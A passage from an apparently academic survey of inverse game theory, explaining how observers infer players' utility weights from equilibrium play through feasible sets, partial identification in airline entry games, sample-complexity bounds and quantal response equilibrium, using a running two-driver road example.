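When players move only once, the observer can work out every regret from the observed outcomes, because the table of features shows what each switch would have brought. In a longer game, a player who deviates may reach a situation that never arises in the observed play, and the player's regret then depends on what the others would have done there. Tang and colleagues construct a game of H steps in which a learned mediator reproduces an expert mediator's behaviour exactly, so that every player gets the same utility under any weights. The expert's recommendations leave the players with no regret, but the learned ones leave one player with a regret of H − 2. The two mediators differ only in what they recommend in a single state, which the players reach only if one of them disobeys.

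More data of the same kind would not help. Tang and colleagues give one algorithm for when the expert's play visits every state with some minimum probability, and another for when the learner can ask the expert what it would recommend in states the play never reached. *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* extends the maximum-entropy choice of equilibrium to games with several steps, again by minimising the worst-case log loss.

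### Why the multipliers are not the true weights

The multipliers behave like utility weights, and Waugh and colleagues suggest using them to estimate the players' preferences. Their estimate of the true weights w* is the average of the vectors λ^f, each counted in proportion to its share of the total allowed by C. They call this a natural estimate and do not prove that it approaches w*.

The two drivers show why it need not. Suppose their true weights are (1, 4), the observer allows all non-negative weights, and play splits evenly as before. The prediction gives zero probability to both drivers being on the highway, and an exponential formula can produce a zero only if the multipliers grow without limit. They grow in the direction (1, 10), because at ten minutes per litre a shared highway causes regret while an empty one causes none. The formula can therefore rule out the shared highway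 without changing the relative odds of the other outcomes. An observer who read this direction as the drivers' preferences would conclude that a litre is worth ten minutes to them, when it is worth four. Ten minutes is the upper end of the range of values that fit the observed play.

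## Reporting every set of weights that fits

Two drivers who always take different roads could value a litre of fuel at anything from zero to ten minutes. An observer who wants to know their preferences, and not only forecast their routes, could report that whole range, which is the feasible set. Barbara and colleagues argue for estimating the whole set first and choosing among its members later, if needed. Each narrowing then rests on a stated assumption that a reader can reject. An observer who knows that the game is symmetric can add this as a constraint. One who needs a single answer can apply a rule such as maximum entropy or the incenter, which picks a point well inside the set.

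### What different patterns of play reveal

The table gives the feasible set for five patterns of play, as a range for w_f/w_t in minutes per litre. The ranges depend on the assumption that the drivers all have the same non-negative weights.

| Observed play | Condition on the weights | Minutes per litre |
|---|---|---|
| One driver always on each road | −10w_t + w_f ≤ 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Each on the highway 25% of days, independently | −5w_t + 1.25w_f = 0 | exactly 4 |
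| Both always on the back road | 10w_t − w_f ≤ 0 | 10 or more |
| Each on the highway 1% of days, independently | −9.8w_t + 1.01w_f = 0 | about 9.7 |
| Both always on the highway | 10w_t + 2w_f ≤ 0 | none |

When each driver independently takes the highway with probability q, indifference fixes the ratio at (10 − 20q)/(1 + q), which approaches ten as q shrinks. At q = 0, the equation becomes an inequality, and every ratio of ten or more fits. This is because a driver who never takes the highway may dislike it slightly or intensely, while one who takes it even once in a hundred days, and isn't making a mistake, must like both roads equally.

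A wide set of weights can still be enough to answer a practical question. Suppose one driver is always on each road, and the city could cut the journey time on an empty highway from 20 minutes to 15. The driver on the highway would then save 15 minutes for one litre, which is worthwhile at every ratio from zero to ten, so the split would remain an equilibrium whatever the true weights are. If a speed limit instead raised the time to 25 minutes, the driver would stay at any ratio below five and leave at any ratio above it. Picking a single ratio from the range would give a definite answer in both cases, but the data determine the answer only for the faster highway.

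Observing the drivers under different conditions narrows the set. If the city imposes the speed limit and the drivers still split up, a litre is worth at most five minutes to them. If a stricter limit raises the time to 27 minutes and both drivers move to the back road, they are giving up three minutes to save a litre, so a litre is worth at least three minutes to them. Kuleshov and Schrijvers formulate the inverse problem for this kind of data, giving the example of drivers who travel over the same network every day while some roads are closed on some days. Each day's game adds inequalities, and the feasible set contains the weights that satisfy all of them.

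### A linear program for large games

With two drivers, there are few enough inequalities for the observer to solve by hand. A city has far too many outcomes to list, but Kuleshov and Schrijvers show that the observer often doesn't need to list them. They describe each player's utility as a sum of components. In a road network, one component might be "the highway with three cars on it", and a driver's utility is the total value of the components on their route. The values are the unknown weights, and the features are ones and zeros that show which components occur.

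Collect player i's weights in a vector v_i. The weights that fit are the solutions of

⟨c_ijk, v_i⟩ ≥ 0 for every player i and every pair of actions j and k that i could take,

where the entries of each v_i add up to 1. For a Nash equilibrium, the vector c_ijk has one entry per component. The entry is the probability that the component occurs when player i takes action j, which i was observed to use, minus the probability that it would occur if i took k instead and the others didn't change.

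A linear program can find weights that satisfy these conditions or show that none exist, so it also tests the model. The observer can add an objective to the program. Minimising and then maximising a single weight gives its range. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values tends to set many of them to zero, which makes the result easier to interpret.

The hard part is computing c_ijk. If 30 other drivers each choose between the highway and another road, their choices can combine in more than a billion ways, and the probability that exactly three take the highway is a sum over thousands of these combinations. Kuleshov and Schrijvers' method works whenever such sums can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game's description. Congestion games meet this condition because a driver cares only about how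 many others use a road.

Let p_j be the probability that the j-th of the other drivers takes the road, and Q_j(L) the probability that exactly L of the first j do. Adding the drivers one at a time gives

Q_j(L) = p_j Q_{j−1}(L−1) + (1 − p_j) Q_{j−1}(L),

starting from Q_0(0) = 1. There are two ways for L of the first j drivers to be on the road: either driver j has joined L − 1 others, or L others are there and driver j has stayed away. For three other drivers who take the highway with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the calculation runs as follows.

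| Other drivers counted so far | None on highway | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A fourth driver who takes the highway therefore has an expected cost of 0.36d(1) + 0.49d(2) + 0.14d(3) + 0.01d(4), where d(L) is the cost of the highway when L cars use it, including the driver's own. This is linear in the unknown costs, so an observer who has measured the minutes and litres at each level of traffic can average them with the same probabilities, leaving only w_t and w_f unknown. With 30 other drivers, the calculation takes fewer than 500 updates.

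Correlated play needs an extra step, because an arbitrary distribution over a billion outcomes would take too long to write down. Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume the distribution is a mixture of a manageable number of independent patterns of play, and every game has a correlated equilibrium of this form. The observer repeats the calculation for each pattern and adds up the results. The same approach covers scheduling games, in which jobs on one machine delay each other, and graphical games, in which players affect only their neighbours in a network. The observer must know who the neighbours are, since inferring the structure of a game along with its utilities is NP-hard in general.

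Explaining a Nash equilibrium is easier than finding one because an observer can see which actions the players use and how often. The hardest part of finding an equilibrium is working out which actions each player uses with positive probability, and two players with ten actions each have more than a million possible combinations. Once the combination is known, only linear conditions remain. The products of probabilities that make the search difficult are known numbers for the observer. However, Kuleshov and Schrijvers remark that if Nash equilibria are intractable to compute, they may be a bad description of human behaviour. An observer who assumes one could then be fitting weights to a condition the players never satisfied.

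### When several equilibria could have produced the data

Economists arrived at feasible sets by studying firms that decide whether to enter a market. A firm's profit depends partly on things the firms know and the economist doesn't, such as the terms of a lease. The economist can't test the equilibrium inequalities one market at a time, because any decision is consistent with some value of the hidden part of profit. Instead, the economist assumes a distribution for the hidden part and compares how often each outcome should occur with how often it does across many markets.

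Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss studied the version with two firms in the early 1990s, and *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) gives a compact form of it. Firm 1 enters if ε_1 − θ_1A_2 ≥ 0, and Firm 2 enters if ε_2 − θ_2A_1 ≥ 0. Here A_i is 1 if firm i enters and 0 if it stays out, ε_i is the profit firm i would make alone, which the economist can't see, and θ_i is what firm i loses if its rival enters too. Suppose ε_1 and ε_2 are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Both firms enter when ε_1 ≥ θ_1 and ε_2 ≥ θ_2, which happens with probability (1 − θ_1)(1 − θ_2). When ε_1 < θ_1 and ε_2 < θ_2, the market has room for only one firm. Either could enter, just as either driver could have the highway, and the model doesn't determine which.

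Suppose the economist finds both firms in 25 per cent of markets, Firm 1 alone in 37.5 per cent and Firm 2 alone in 37.5 per cent. If a fair coin decides who gets each contested market, then θ_1 and θ_2 are both 0.5. If Firm 1 always gets them, the same frequencies imply θ_1 = 0.6 and θ_2 = 0.375, and if Firm 2 always does, the values are swapped. The economist can conclude that θ_1 lies between 0.375 and 0.6, and that each value of θ_1 goes with one value of θ_2. Data from more markets would not narrow this range. The observer of the two drivers didn't have this problem, because only the weights in the drivers' utilities were hidden, and the equilibrium inequalities hold for whichever equilibrium the drivers settled on.

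Some economists avoided the difficulty by assuming a rule for choosing among equilibria. Bresnahan and Reiss predicted only the number of firms, which is one in every contested market. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, accepted that the model was incomplete, meaning that it leaves the outcome open in some cases, and distinguished this from being incoherent. An incomplete model still restricts the frequency of every outcome:

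P(the outcome is the only equilibrium) ≤ observed frequency ≤ P(the outcome is an equilibrium).

The frequency equals the upper limit if the firms choose this outcome whenever it is an equilibrium, and the lower limit if they choose it only when there is no other equilibrium. Estimating the set of parameters that satisfy such limits is called partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Tamer's paper, and the airline study that followed it, with substantially broadening the method's scope by applying it to games with several equilibria.

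### Airlines choosing their routes

*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) covered 2,742 US markets, each a trip between two airports, in the second quarter of 2001. Ciliberto and Tamer tracked American, Delta, United and Southwest individually and grouped the other carriers into medium-sized airlines and small low-cost carriers. These six players could serve a market in 64 combinations. They modeled an airline's profit as a weighted sum of features, such as population, distance and the airline's presence at the two airports, plus an effect for each rival in the market and a hidden part.

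For any proposed weights, Ciliberto and Tamer simulated the hidden part many times and checked which of the 64 combinations were equilibria. A combination counted towards its upper probability limit in every simulation where it was an equilibrium, and towards its lower limit only where it was the sole equilibrium. They then measured how far the observed frequencies fell outside these limits and kept all the weights they could not reject at the 95 per cent level.

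A market may be able to support either one large airline or two small ones, so predicting the number of firms would not have worked here. When Ciliberto and Tamer let each airline have its own effect on its rivals, 52 per cent of markets had equilibria with different numbers of firms. Steven Berry had earlier ruled this out by assuming that all airlines affect each other equally. The table compares the estimates with and without that assumption.

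| Airline present in the market | Effect on rivals' profits |
|---|---|
| Any, if all have the same effect | −14.2 to −10.6 |
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| United | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Medium-sized airlines | −11.5 to −9.4 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 |

The scale of utilities is arbitrary, so only comparisons are meaningful. The ranges for small low-cost carriers and American don't overlap, so we can tell that the low-cost carriers deter their rivals more. Assuming that all airlines affect their rivals equally also seems to have distorted other weights. The estimated effect of a market's distance was between 4.4 and 7.0 under that assumption, and between 0.1 and 1.0 without it. The ranges allow for sampling error and the unknown choice of equilibrium, but not every combination of values within them fits the data. In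 about a third of the markets, the model's equilibria included the observed combination of airlines.

A feature that affects one airline's profit but not its rivals' can narrow the ranges. Ciliberto and Tamer used the extra distance an airline would have to fly to connect through its nearest hub. If this makes a market expensive enough, the airline will stay out whatever the others do, and a rival's decision becomes a single-agent choice. They prove that in the two-firm game, enough such variation for both firms identifies the parameters exactly. Closing the highway to Driver 1 would have a similar effect, because Driver 2 would then choose between 20 minutes with 3 litres and 30 minutes with 2.

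A set of weights can also produce a forecast. Ciliberto and Tamer simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport, in 93 markets. They repeated the simulation for all the weights in their estimated set and found that the share of markets without service would fall by 62 to 65 per cent. They worried that this might be an overestimate, but noted that after a partial repeal in 2006, Southwest had begun one-stop or connecting service to 43 cities beyond the restricted area.

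Calculating these ranges requires no assumption about which equilibrium the airlines choose, but it does require assuming that the hidden part of profit is normally distributed and that each airline's wider network is fixed. If either assumption is wrong, the true weights may lie outside the reported set. Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer later modelled entry and pricing together in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* and found that ignoring the airlines' choice of markets biases estimates of how strongly demand responds to price.

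### Removing weights that don't belong

Limits on separate outcomes can also leave the set too large. When several equilibria are possible, the probabilities of choosing each one must add up to 1, but separate limits don't enforce this. Some weights may satisfy the limits even though no way of choosing among the equilibria would produce the observed frequencies. A set that contains no such weights is called sharp. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* notes that the simple limits already give a sharp set in the two-firm game.

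Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari characterised sharp sets for more complex models, but their method tests one candidate game at a time and becomes intractable when the games are large. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) efficiently describes the whole sharp set when the observer sees equilibria of perturbed versions of a game. It also gives an algorithm for computing the set's diameter, the greatest distance between any two games in it, which measures how much the observations leave undecided. The observer can add linear restrictions, such as requiring one player's gain to be the other's loss, and check whether any game that satisfies them fits the observations.

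The speed limits on the highway were perturbations in this sense. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, drivers who always split up could have a w_f anywhere from 0 to 0.91. Their responses to the two speed limits narrow that range to between 0.75 and 0.83, less than a tenth of its original width.

### How much data the whole set requires

The calculations for the drivers used known probabilities. Barbara and colleagues ask how many rounds of play an observer needs to see to estimate the probabilities well enough. In their setting, two players have n actions each, and every payoff is an unknown number between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observer's estimate must be within Hausdorff distance ε of the true feasible set. This means that every point in either set is within ε of some point in the other, so the estimate cannot miss a large part of the true set or extend far beyond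 it.

If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no number of rounds is sure to be enough. The range of weights that fit can shrink suddenly when drivers who seemed never to use the highway turn out to use it occasionally. If each of the two drivers takes the highway one day in a hundred, there is a 5 per cent chance that neither has used it after 149 days. At one day in a thousand, the same chance remains after about 1,500 days. Until one of them uses it, the observer cannot tell whether a litre is worth almost exactly ten minutes or any amount above ten. Barbara and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that the required number of rounds has no upper limit.

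One remedy is to assume that players never use an action with a positive probability smaller than some known π_min. The number of rounds needed is then of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term covers finding out which actions the players use, and the second covers estimating how often they use them.

Another remedy is to allow a tolerance α, so that the set includes all payoffs under which neither player could gain more than α by deviating. The tolerance absorbs rare actions. Since payoffs differ by at most 2, a player who takes a bad action with probability p loses at most 2p on average, so an action with a probability below α/2 no longer forces any payoffs to be equal. Barbara and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed is now of order

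(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α).

They prove that no method can do better in the worst case and that a simple method does as well when ε is small. In that method, the observer counts how often each player took each action and returns all the payoffs under which those frequencies are an equilibrium with tolerance α.

The factor of α comes from actions that are just common enough to matter. Suppose certain payoffs fit the true probabilities, but under the observed frequencies they give a player a regret of g, slightly more than α. Multiplying the payoffs by α/g reduces the regret to α, and it changes the payoffs by at most ε if g exceeds α by at most about εα. Regret therefore has to be estimated to within about εα. This takes fewer than the usual 1/(εα)² or so rounds, because players whose regret is at most α can take actions that greatly reduce their payoff only with a total probability of about α/2.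 The observed frequency of these actions has a variance of at most α/2 per round, which cancels one factor of α and leaves 1/(ε²α).

For ten actions each, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 million rounds, up to a constant factor. Reducing α to 0.01 raises this to about 50 million. Waugh and colleagues' method needed only a few hundred observations in the earlier example with seven drivers, but it estimated regrets averaged over a few features. Those regrets change gradually as the probabilities change, whereas a feasible set can change abruptly.

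A larger tolerance requires less data but includes more weights. If the drivers' weights are scaled to add up to 1, a tolerance α of 0.02 is worth six seconds to a driver who values a litre at four minutes. With this tolerance, if both drivers always take the back road, the feasible set starts at 9.8 minutes per litre instead of 10 and still has no upper limit. If each takes the highway one day in a hundred, the set starts at 9.5 and also has no upper limit, so the tolerance prevents the collapse but loses the exact answer of 9.7. If each takes the highway a quarter of the time, the estimate loses much less precision, with a range of 3.9 to 4.3. Barbara and colleagues point out that an observer can use a tolerance even when the players are in exact equilibrium, because the true payoffs remain in the larger set.

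### Whether the set is too large to use

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, object to feasible sets on practical grounds. They study a single agent, but the difficulties carry over to games. A feasible set usually contains infinitely many reward functions, so no program can list them all, and learning the set can require too much data. They prove the second point with an agent that chooses between two actions in each of S states. The first action earns an unknown weight θ, between −1 and 1, and the second earns nothing. If the agent takes the first action in every state, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second action in one state and the first in all the others, only θ = 0 fits. The observer must therefore check all S states to be sure of the set, which is impractical if there are millions of them. Describing rewards with a few features doesn't help, since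 this example has only one.

The complaint about listing is easier to answer than the complaint about data. For games like the drivers', finitely many linear inequalities describe the feasible set completely. The observer can use them to check whether particular weights are feasible, or to find the range of any one weight, without listing the set's members.

Lazzati and colleagues suggest grading each proposed reward by how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under that reward. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup. Two proposed rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, but the shortfall is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. Their algorithm takes one proposed reward at a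 time and tests whether its shortfall is acceptable. When both the rewards and the environment's dynamics are linear in known features, the amount of data the algorithm needs to learn the dynamics depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

In a game, the matching grade for a set of weights is the regret of the observed play under those weights. For the drivers who each use the highway one day in a hundred, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, each driver's regret would be about 0.005 if a litre were worth 20 minutes and about 0.78 if it were worth five. An exact feasible set rejects both values, because only 9.7 minutes fits. An observer who had not yet seen anyone on the highway would calculate regrets of 0 and 0.83, so the grades hardly depend on whether the rare trips have appeared in the data. The observer must fix the scale of the weights before comparing grades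 and decide how much regret to accept, which amounts to choosing the tolerance α.

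## Assuming a model of mistakes to get one answer

A tolerance lets the observer accept imperfect play, but it treats all mistakes below the limit alike. Real mistakes tend to follow a pattern. For example, drivers often pick a road that takes an extra minute but rarely one that takes an extra hour. An observer who describes this pattern with a formula can use the mistakes as evidence, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much utility the agent loses by making it. The observer may then arrive at a single set of weights, even where assuming exact equilibrium would leave a wide range of possible weights or none.

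### Logit quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took statistical models of noisy individual choice and applied them to games. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player favours actions with higher expected utility but sometimes takes worse ones, and the expected utilities already allow for the other players' mistakes. The usual version is the logit formula,

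σ_i(a) = exp(λU_i(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU_i(b)),

where σ_i(a) is the probability that player i takes action a, U_i(a) is the expected utility of a given how the others play, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0, players choose at random. As λ grows, mistakes die out and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. For any two actions, the formula implies

log(σ_i(a) / σ_i(b)) = λ(U_i(a) − U_i(b)).

If λ = 1, a player takes an action about 2.7 times as often as one that is a unit worse, and 20 times as often as one that is three units worse.

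The formula has two common derivations. In one, the player adds a random error to each expected utility and takes the action with the highest total. The error may be a miscalculation or something the player cares about that the observer hasn't measured, such as the hidden part of an airline's profit. In the other, the player maximises expected utility plus 1/λ times the entropy of their strategy. Machine learning researchers call this an entropy-regularised game and 1/λ the temperature.

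Laboratory experiments give some reason to prefer QRE to Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two choices match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the experimenter raises the first player's prize for matching on one action. In a Nash equilibrium the first player's behaviour stays the same, because it has to keep the second player indifferent, and the second player's payoffs haven't changed. In a QRE the first player chooses that action more often. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites several experiments in which people did so.

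### The two drivers with mistakes

Suppose again that each driver independently takes the highway on a quarter of days. Exact equilibrium implied that a litre is worth four minutes. The logit formula gives

log(0.25 / 0.75) = 5λw_t − 1.25λw_f.

The left-hand side is −1.10, so the highway must be somewhat worse than the back road, and drivers who take it are making a mistake. Rearranging gives

w_f / w_t = 4 + 0.88 / (λw_t).

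If λw_t is 1, a litre is worth 4.9 minutes, and if λw_t is 0.1, it is worth 12.8 minutes. The value approaches four minutes only as the precision becomes infinite. So in this single game, allowing for mistakes makes any value above four minutes possible, where before there was one exact answer.

Now suppose that on some days roadworks raise the back road's journey time to 40 minutes, and that on those days each driver takes the highway half the time. The observer has two equations:

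5λw_t − 1.25λw_f = −1.10 on ordinary days, and
10λw_t − 1.5λw_f = 0 on roadworks days.

The solution is λw_t = 0.33 and λw_f = 2.2, so a litre is worth 6.7 minutes. An observer who assumed exact equilibrium would have valued a litre at four minutes on ordinary days and 6.7 on roadworks days, and would have had to conclude that no weights fit both kinds of day.

Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so this fit is no evidence for the model. Data from a third kind of day would test it. If the back road took 35 minutes, the model with the same numbers would predict that each driver takes the highway 37 per cent of the time, assuming both behave alike.

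The estimates are also sensitive to sampling error. With 100 observed choices on roadworks days, the share on the highway has a standard error of five percentage points. A share of 45 per cent would have given a ratio of 8.3 minutes per litre, and 55 per cent would have given 5.6. Over the same range, λw_t goes from 0.21 to 0.56, so the data determine it less precisely than the ratio.

### Estimating the weights in larger games

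One general method is maximum likelihood. The researcher proposes some weights, computes the equilibrium, checks how probable it makes the observed choices, and adjusts the weights to make those choices more probable. To find the direction of adjustment, the researcher needs the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to the weights, but the equilibrium has no explicit formula to differentiate. In 2018, Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Zico Kolter showed how to compute this derivative in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, by differentiating the conditions that define the equilibrium. This let them put a game inside a neural network and learn its payoffs by gradient descent.

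The drivers show why the derivative has to go through the equilibrium. Write q for the probability that each driver takes the highway on an ordinary day. Differentiating both sides of

log(q / (1 − q)) = (10 − 20q)λw_t − (1 + q)λw_f

with respect to λw_f gives

dq / d(λw_f) = −(1 + q) / (1/(q(1 − q)) + 20λw_t + λw_f).

At the estimated values this is −0.09. If one driver's dislike of using fuel increased while the other's behaviour stayed fixed, the figure would be −0.23. The true effect is smaller because both drivers avoid the highway more, which leaves it emptier and more attractive.

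A zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium for a given precision, but the drivers' game isn't zero-sum. At the estimated values it has another equilibrium, in which one driver takes the highway on 74 per cent of days and the other on fewer than 1 per cent. An algorithm that found this equilibrium would compare the data with the wrong prediction.

The method in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* avoids computing an equilibrium. The researcher counts how often each player takes each action and puts the frequencies into equations like those for the two drivers, which are linear in the weights. Least squares then gives the weights. If the players in a zero-sum game have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations, one for each action other than a reference action for each player. If the precision is known, the data identify d weights exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank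 d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. Ordinary days alone were not enough for the two drivers because there are two weights but the rank is one. Each driver supplies one equation, and the equations are identical because the drivers behave alike.

The squared error in the estimated payoffs shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. The N needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. Rare actions cause difficulty here too, because the equations contain logarithms of frequencies, and an action not yet observed has a frequency of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Every action in a logit equilibrium has a positive probability, so the number of observations needed is finite, but it can be very large when some of these probabilities are tiny.

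When the rank is too low, the researcher can report a confidence set instead. It contains every weight vector that satisfies the estimated equations to within a threshold and whose length is at most a chosen limit. If the threshold shrinks like 1/N, the set's distance from the true feasible set falls like 1/√N.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* also suggests that a researcher who needs one answer could take the shortest vector in the set. This would work badly for the drivers on ordinary days. The shortest solution is λw_t = −0.21 and λw_f = 0.05, which would mean that the drivers enjoy delay. Requiring non-negative weights changes it to λw_t = 0 and λw_f = 0.88, which would mean that they care only about fuel. Both answers come from the selection rule, because the data fit every ratio above four equally well.

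### Separating the weights from the precision

The calculations for the drivers produced λw_t and λw_f but not λ by itself. The precision λ and the weights appear only as a product, so doubling the weights and halving the precision leaves the players' behavior unchanged. Careless players with a lot at stake can therefore behave exactly like careful players with little at stake.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* deals with this by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. The method estimates the product of the weights and the precision λ by least squares, then divides the product by its length, which is λ, to get the weights. For the drivers, the product (0.33, 2.2) has length 2.2, so λ is 2.2 and the weights are (0.15, 0.99). The solution is unique if the rank condition holds and the players are not choosing completely at random.

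The paper tests the method on simulated zero-sum games with ten actions per player, five features, weights of length 1 and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 observations, the average error in the weights was 0.12. The earlier method, which requires the temperature as an input, had an error of 0.14 with the right value, 0.50 with a value of 1 and 1.04 with a value of 4. The two larger errors are almost entirely errors of scale. For example, assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated weights, which gives an error of 0.5 for a vector of length 1. The relative importance of the features hardly changes, and the paper finds the same when the assumed length of the weights is wrong, even by a factor of ten.

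Fixing the length therefore doesn't affect the estimate of how many minutes a litre is worth, but it doesn't reveal how careful the drivers are. If the observer measured fuel in tenths of a litre, the product would become (0.33, 0.22), and the same behaviour would yield a precision of 0.40 instead of 2.2. Similarly, if one driver's product is twice another's, the first driver may care twice as much about both time and fuel, or may care the same amount and be more careful. An observer who assumes that both are equally careful can say who minds delay more, but that conclusion depends on the assumption. Some researchers go further and argue that behaviour alone can never separate an agent's rationality from its values.

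### Games with several steps

In a game with several steps, a player's choice also depends on what the player expects to happen later. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the model to these games by applying the logit formula to each decision separately, so that players allow for mistakes at later steps, including their own.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* inverts a model of this kind for zero-sum Markov games, in which the players' actions determine both the current reward and the probabilities of the next state. The log-odds of the players' actions now reveal long-run values, which combine the reward with everything expected to follow. The method works backwards from the last step:

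1. Estimate how often each player takes each action in each state.
2. Solve the linear equations for the long-run value of each pair of actions.
3. Average these values over the players' choices and add the entropy terms, which gives the value of being in each state.
4. Estimate from the data how actions lead to next states, and subtract the discounted value of the next state from the long-run value. The remainder is the reward.

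The observer can identify the reward at one step only if the rank condition holds at that step and at all later ones. The players must also visit every state often enough for the observer to estimate the frequencies, unless the observer assumes that behaviour in different states follows a common formula.

Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon addressed larger games in 2019 with multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. For each player, their method trains one network to imitate the recorded behaviour and another to distinguish the imitation from the recording. The second network is structured so that the researcher can extract a reward function from it. The method's equilibrium is the long-run distribution of the players' joint actions when they take turns responding, with logit mistakes, to the others' current actions. This differs from a QRE, in which players respond only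 to the others' average behaviour.

The difference is large for the two drivers. With λw_t = 0.33 and λw_f = 2.2, a driver takes the highway three times out of four when they can see that it is empty, and almost never when they can see that it is occupied. In the long run the two drivers take different roads on 86 per cent of days and hardly ever meet on the highway. In the QRE with the same weights, they take different roads on only 38 per cent of days and meet on the highway on 6 per cent. An observer therefore needs to know what the drivers could see when they chose, as well as how they make mistakes.

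### Any play fits if the errors are unrestricted

All these estimates depend on the logit formula. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that an observer can infer nothing about utilities from play in a single game by assuming only that players add random errors to their expected utilities and that each error averages zero. For any utilities, and any pattern of play in which every action has a positive probability, some distribution of errors makes that pattern a QRE. This holds even if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution.

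If the drivers who take the highway on a quarter of days care only about time, with weights (1, 0), the highway is better for them by an average of five units, and they ought to take it more often than not. But if they make no error about the back road and misjudge the highway by +18 with probability one quarter and −6 with probability three quarters, their error averages zero and the highway looks better on exactly a quarter of days. If a litre were instead worth 20 minutes, the highway would be worse by 20 units, and errors of +24 and −8 with the same probabilities would produce the same behaviour.

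Requiring the two errors to have the same distribution doesn't help. Suppose the error on the back road is uniformly distributed from −12 to 12. When it is below −6, the error on the highway is 18 higher, and otherwise it is 6 lower. The error on the highway is then also uniformly distributed from −12 to 12, and the difference between the two is again +18 a quarter of the time and −6 the rest of the time.

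Haile and colleagues conclude that if every set of utilities fits every pattern of play, then play in one game contains no information about utilities. Exact equilibrium at least narrowed the weights to a range. They don't see this as a reason to give up QRE, but it means that a good fit is informative only to the extent that the assumptions about the errors limit what the model can fit. The logit formula can be very restrictive when players have three or more actions and known payoffs, because changing λ moves all the probabilities together along a curve. With two roads and unknown weights, it restricts very little. If the weights are non-negative, it rules out only play in which both drivers take the highway more than half the time.

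### Restricting the errors and comparing games

Goeree and colleagues replied to an early version of this argument by placing conditions on behaviour instead of choosing a formula. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected utilities. Raising one action's expected utility makes the player take it more often, and players take better actions more often than worse ones. The last condition, monotonicity, excludes the strange errors above, which made drivers usually take the worse road. In a version of matching pennies where one prize is nine times the usual size, regular QRE allows only a sixth of the possible combinations of the two players' probabilities.

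Some plausible kinds of error can violate monotonicity. Goeree and colleagues describe someone choosing between options worth 1, 2 and 3 who is very unsure about the value of the first and almost certain about the others. This person takes the worst option about half the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

For the two drivers, monotonicity alone is enough to determine how many minutes a litre is worth. They take the highway less than half the time on ordinary days, so it must be the worse road, and a litre must be worth more than four minutes. On roadworks days they use both roads equally, so the roads must be equally good then, and a litre must be worth 6.7 minutes. The earlier estimate of the ratio therefore didn't depend on the logit formula, which affected only the estimate of precision.

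That was a lucky feature of the example. Suppose the drivers had taken the highway on 40 per cent of roadworks days instead of half. Monotonicity would then imply only that a litre is worth more than 8.6 minutes. To get an upper limit, the observer has to compare the two kinds of day and assume that the distribution of errors is the same on both, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. Since the drivers used the highway more on roadworks days, its advantage over the back road must have been greater then:

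12w_t − 1.4w_f > 5w_t − 1.25w_f.

This puts the value of a litre below 47 minutes. Within the range from 8.6 to 47, the logit formula gives 10.8, and normally distributed errors would give 10.9. An observer who assumes either distribution of errors gets a precise answer, but the conditions that Goeree and colleagues defend as economically reasonable still allow most of the range.

Invariance is open to doubt. Goeree and colleagues point out that people often make 25-cent errors when deciding about hundreds of dollars but seldom when deciding about pennies. Haile and colleagues cite several studies in which a single error distribution fitted poorly across games, or the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. If the drivers' precision were halved on roadworks days, perhaps because unfamiliar delays are harder to judge, the logit estimate would rise from 10.8 to 17.4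 minutes per litre.

Comparing games also makes it possible to test QRE without choosing a formula for the errors. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, use the fact that, under invariance, players must shift probability towards actions whose expected utility has risen. For two games this means

Σ_a (U′(a) − U(a)) × (σ′(a) − σ(a)) ≥ 0,

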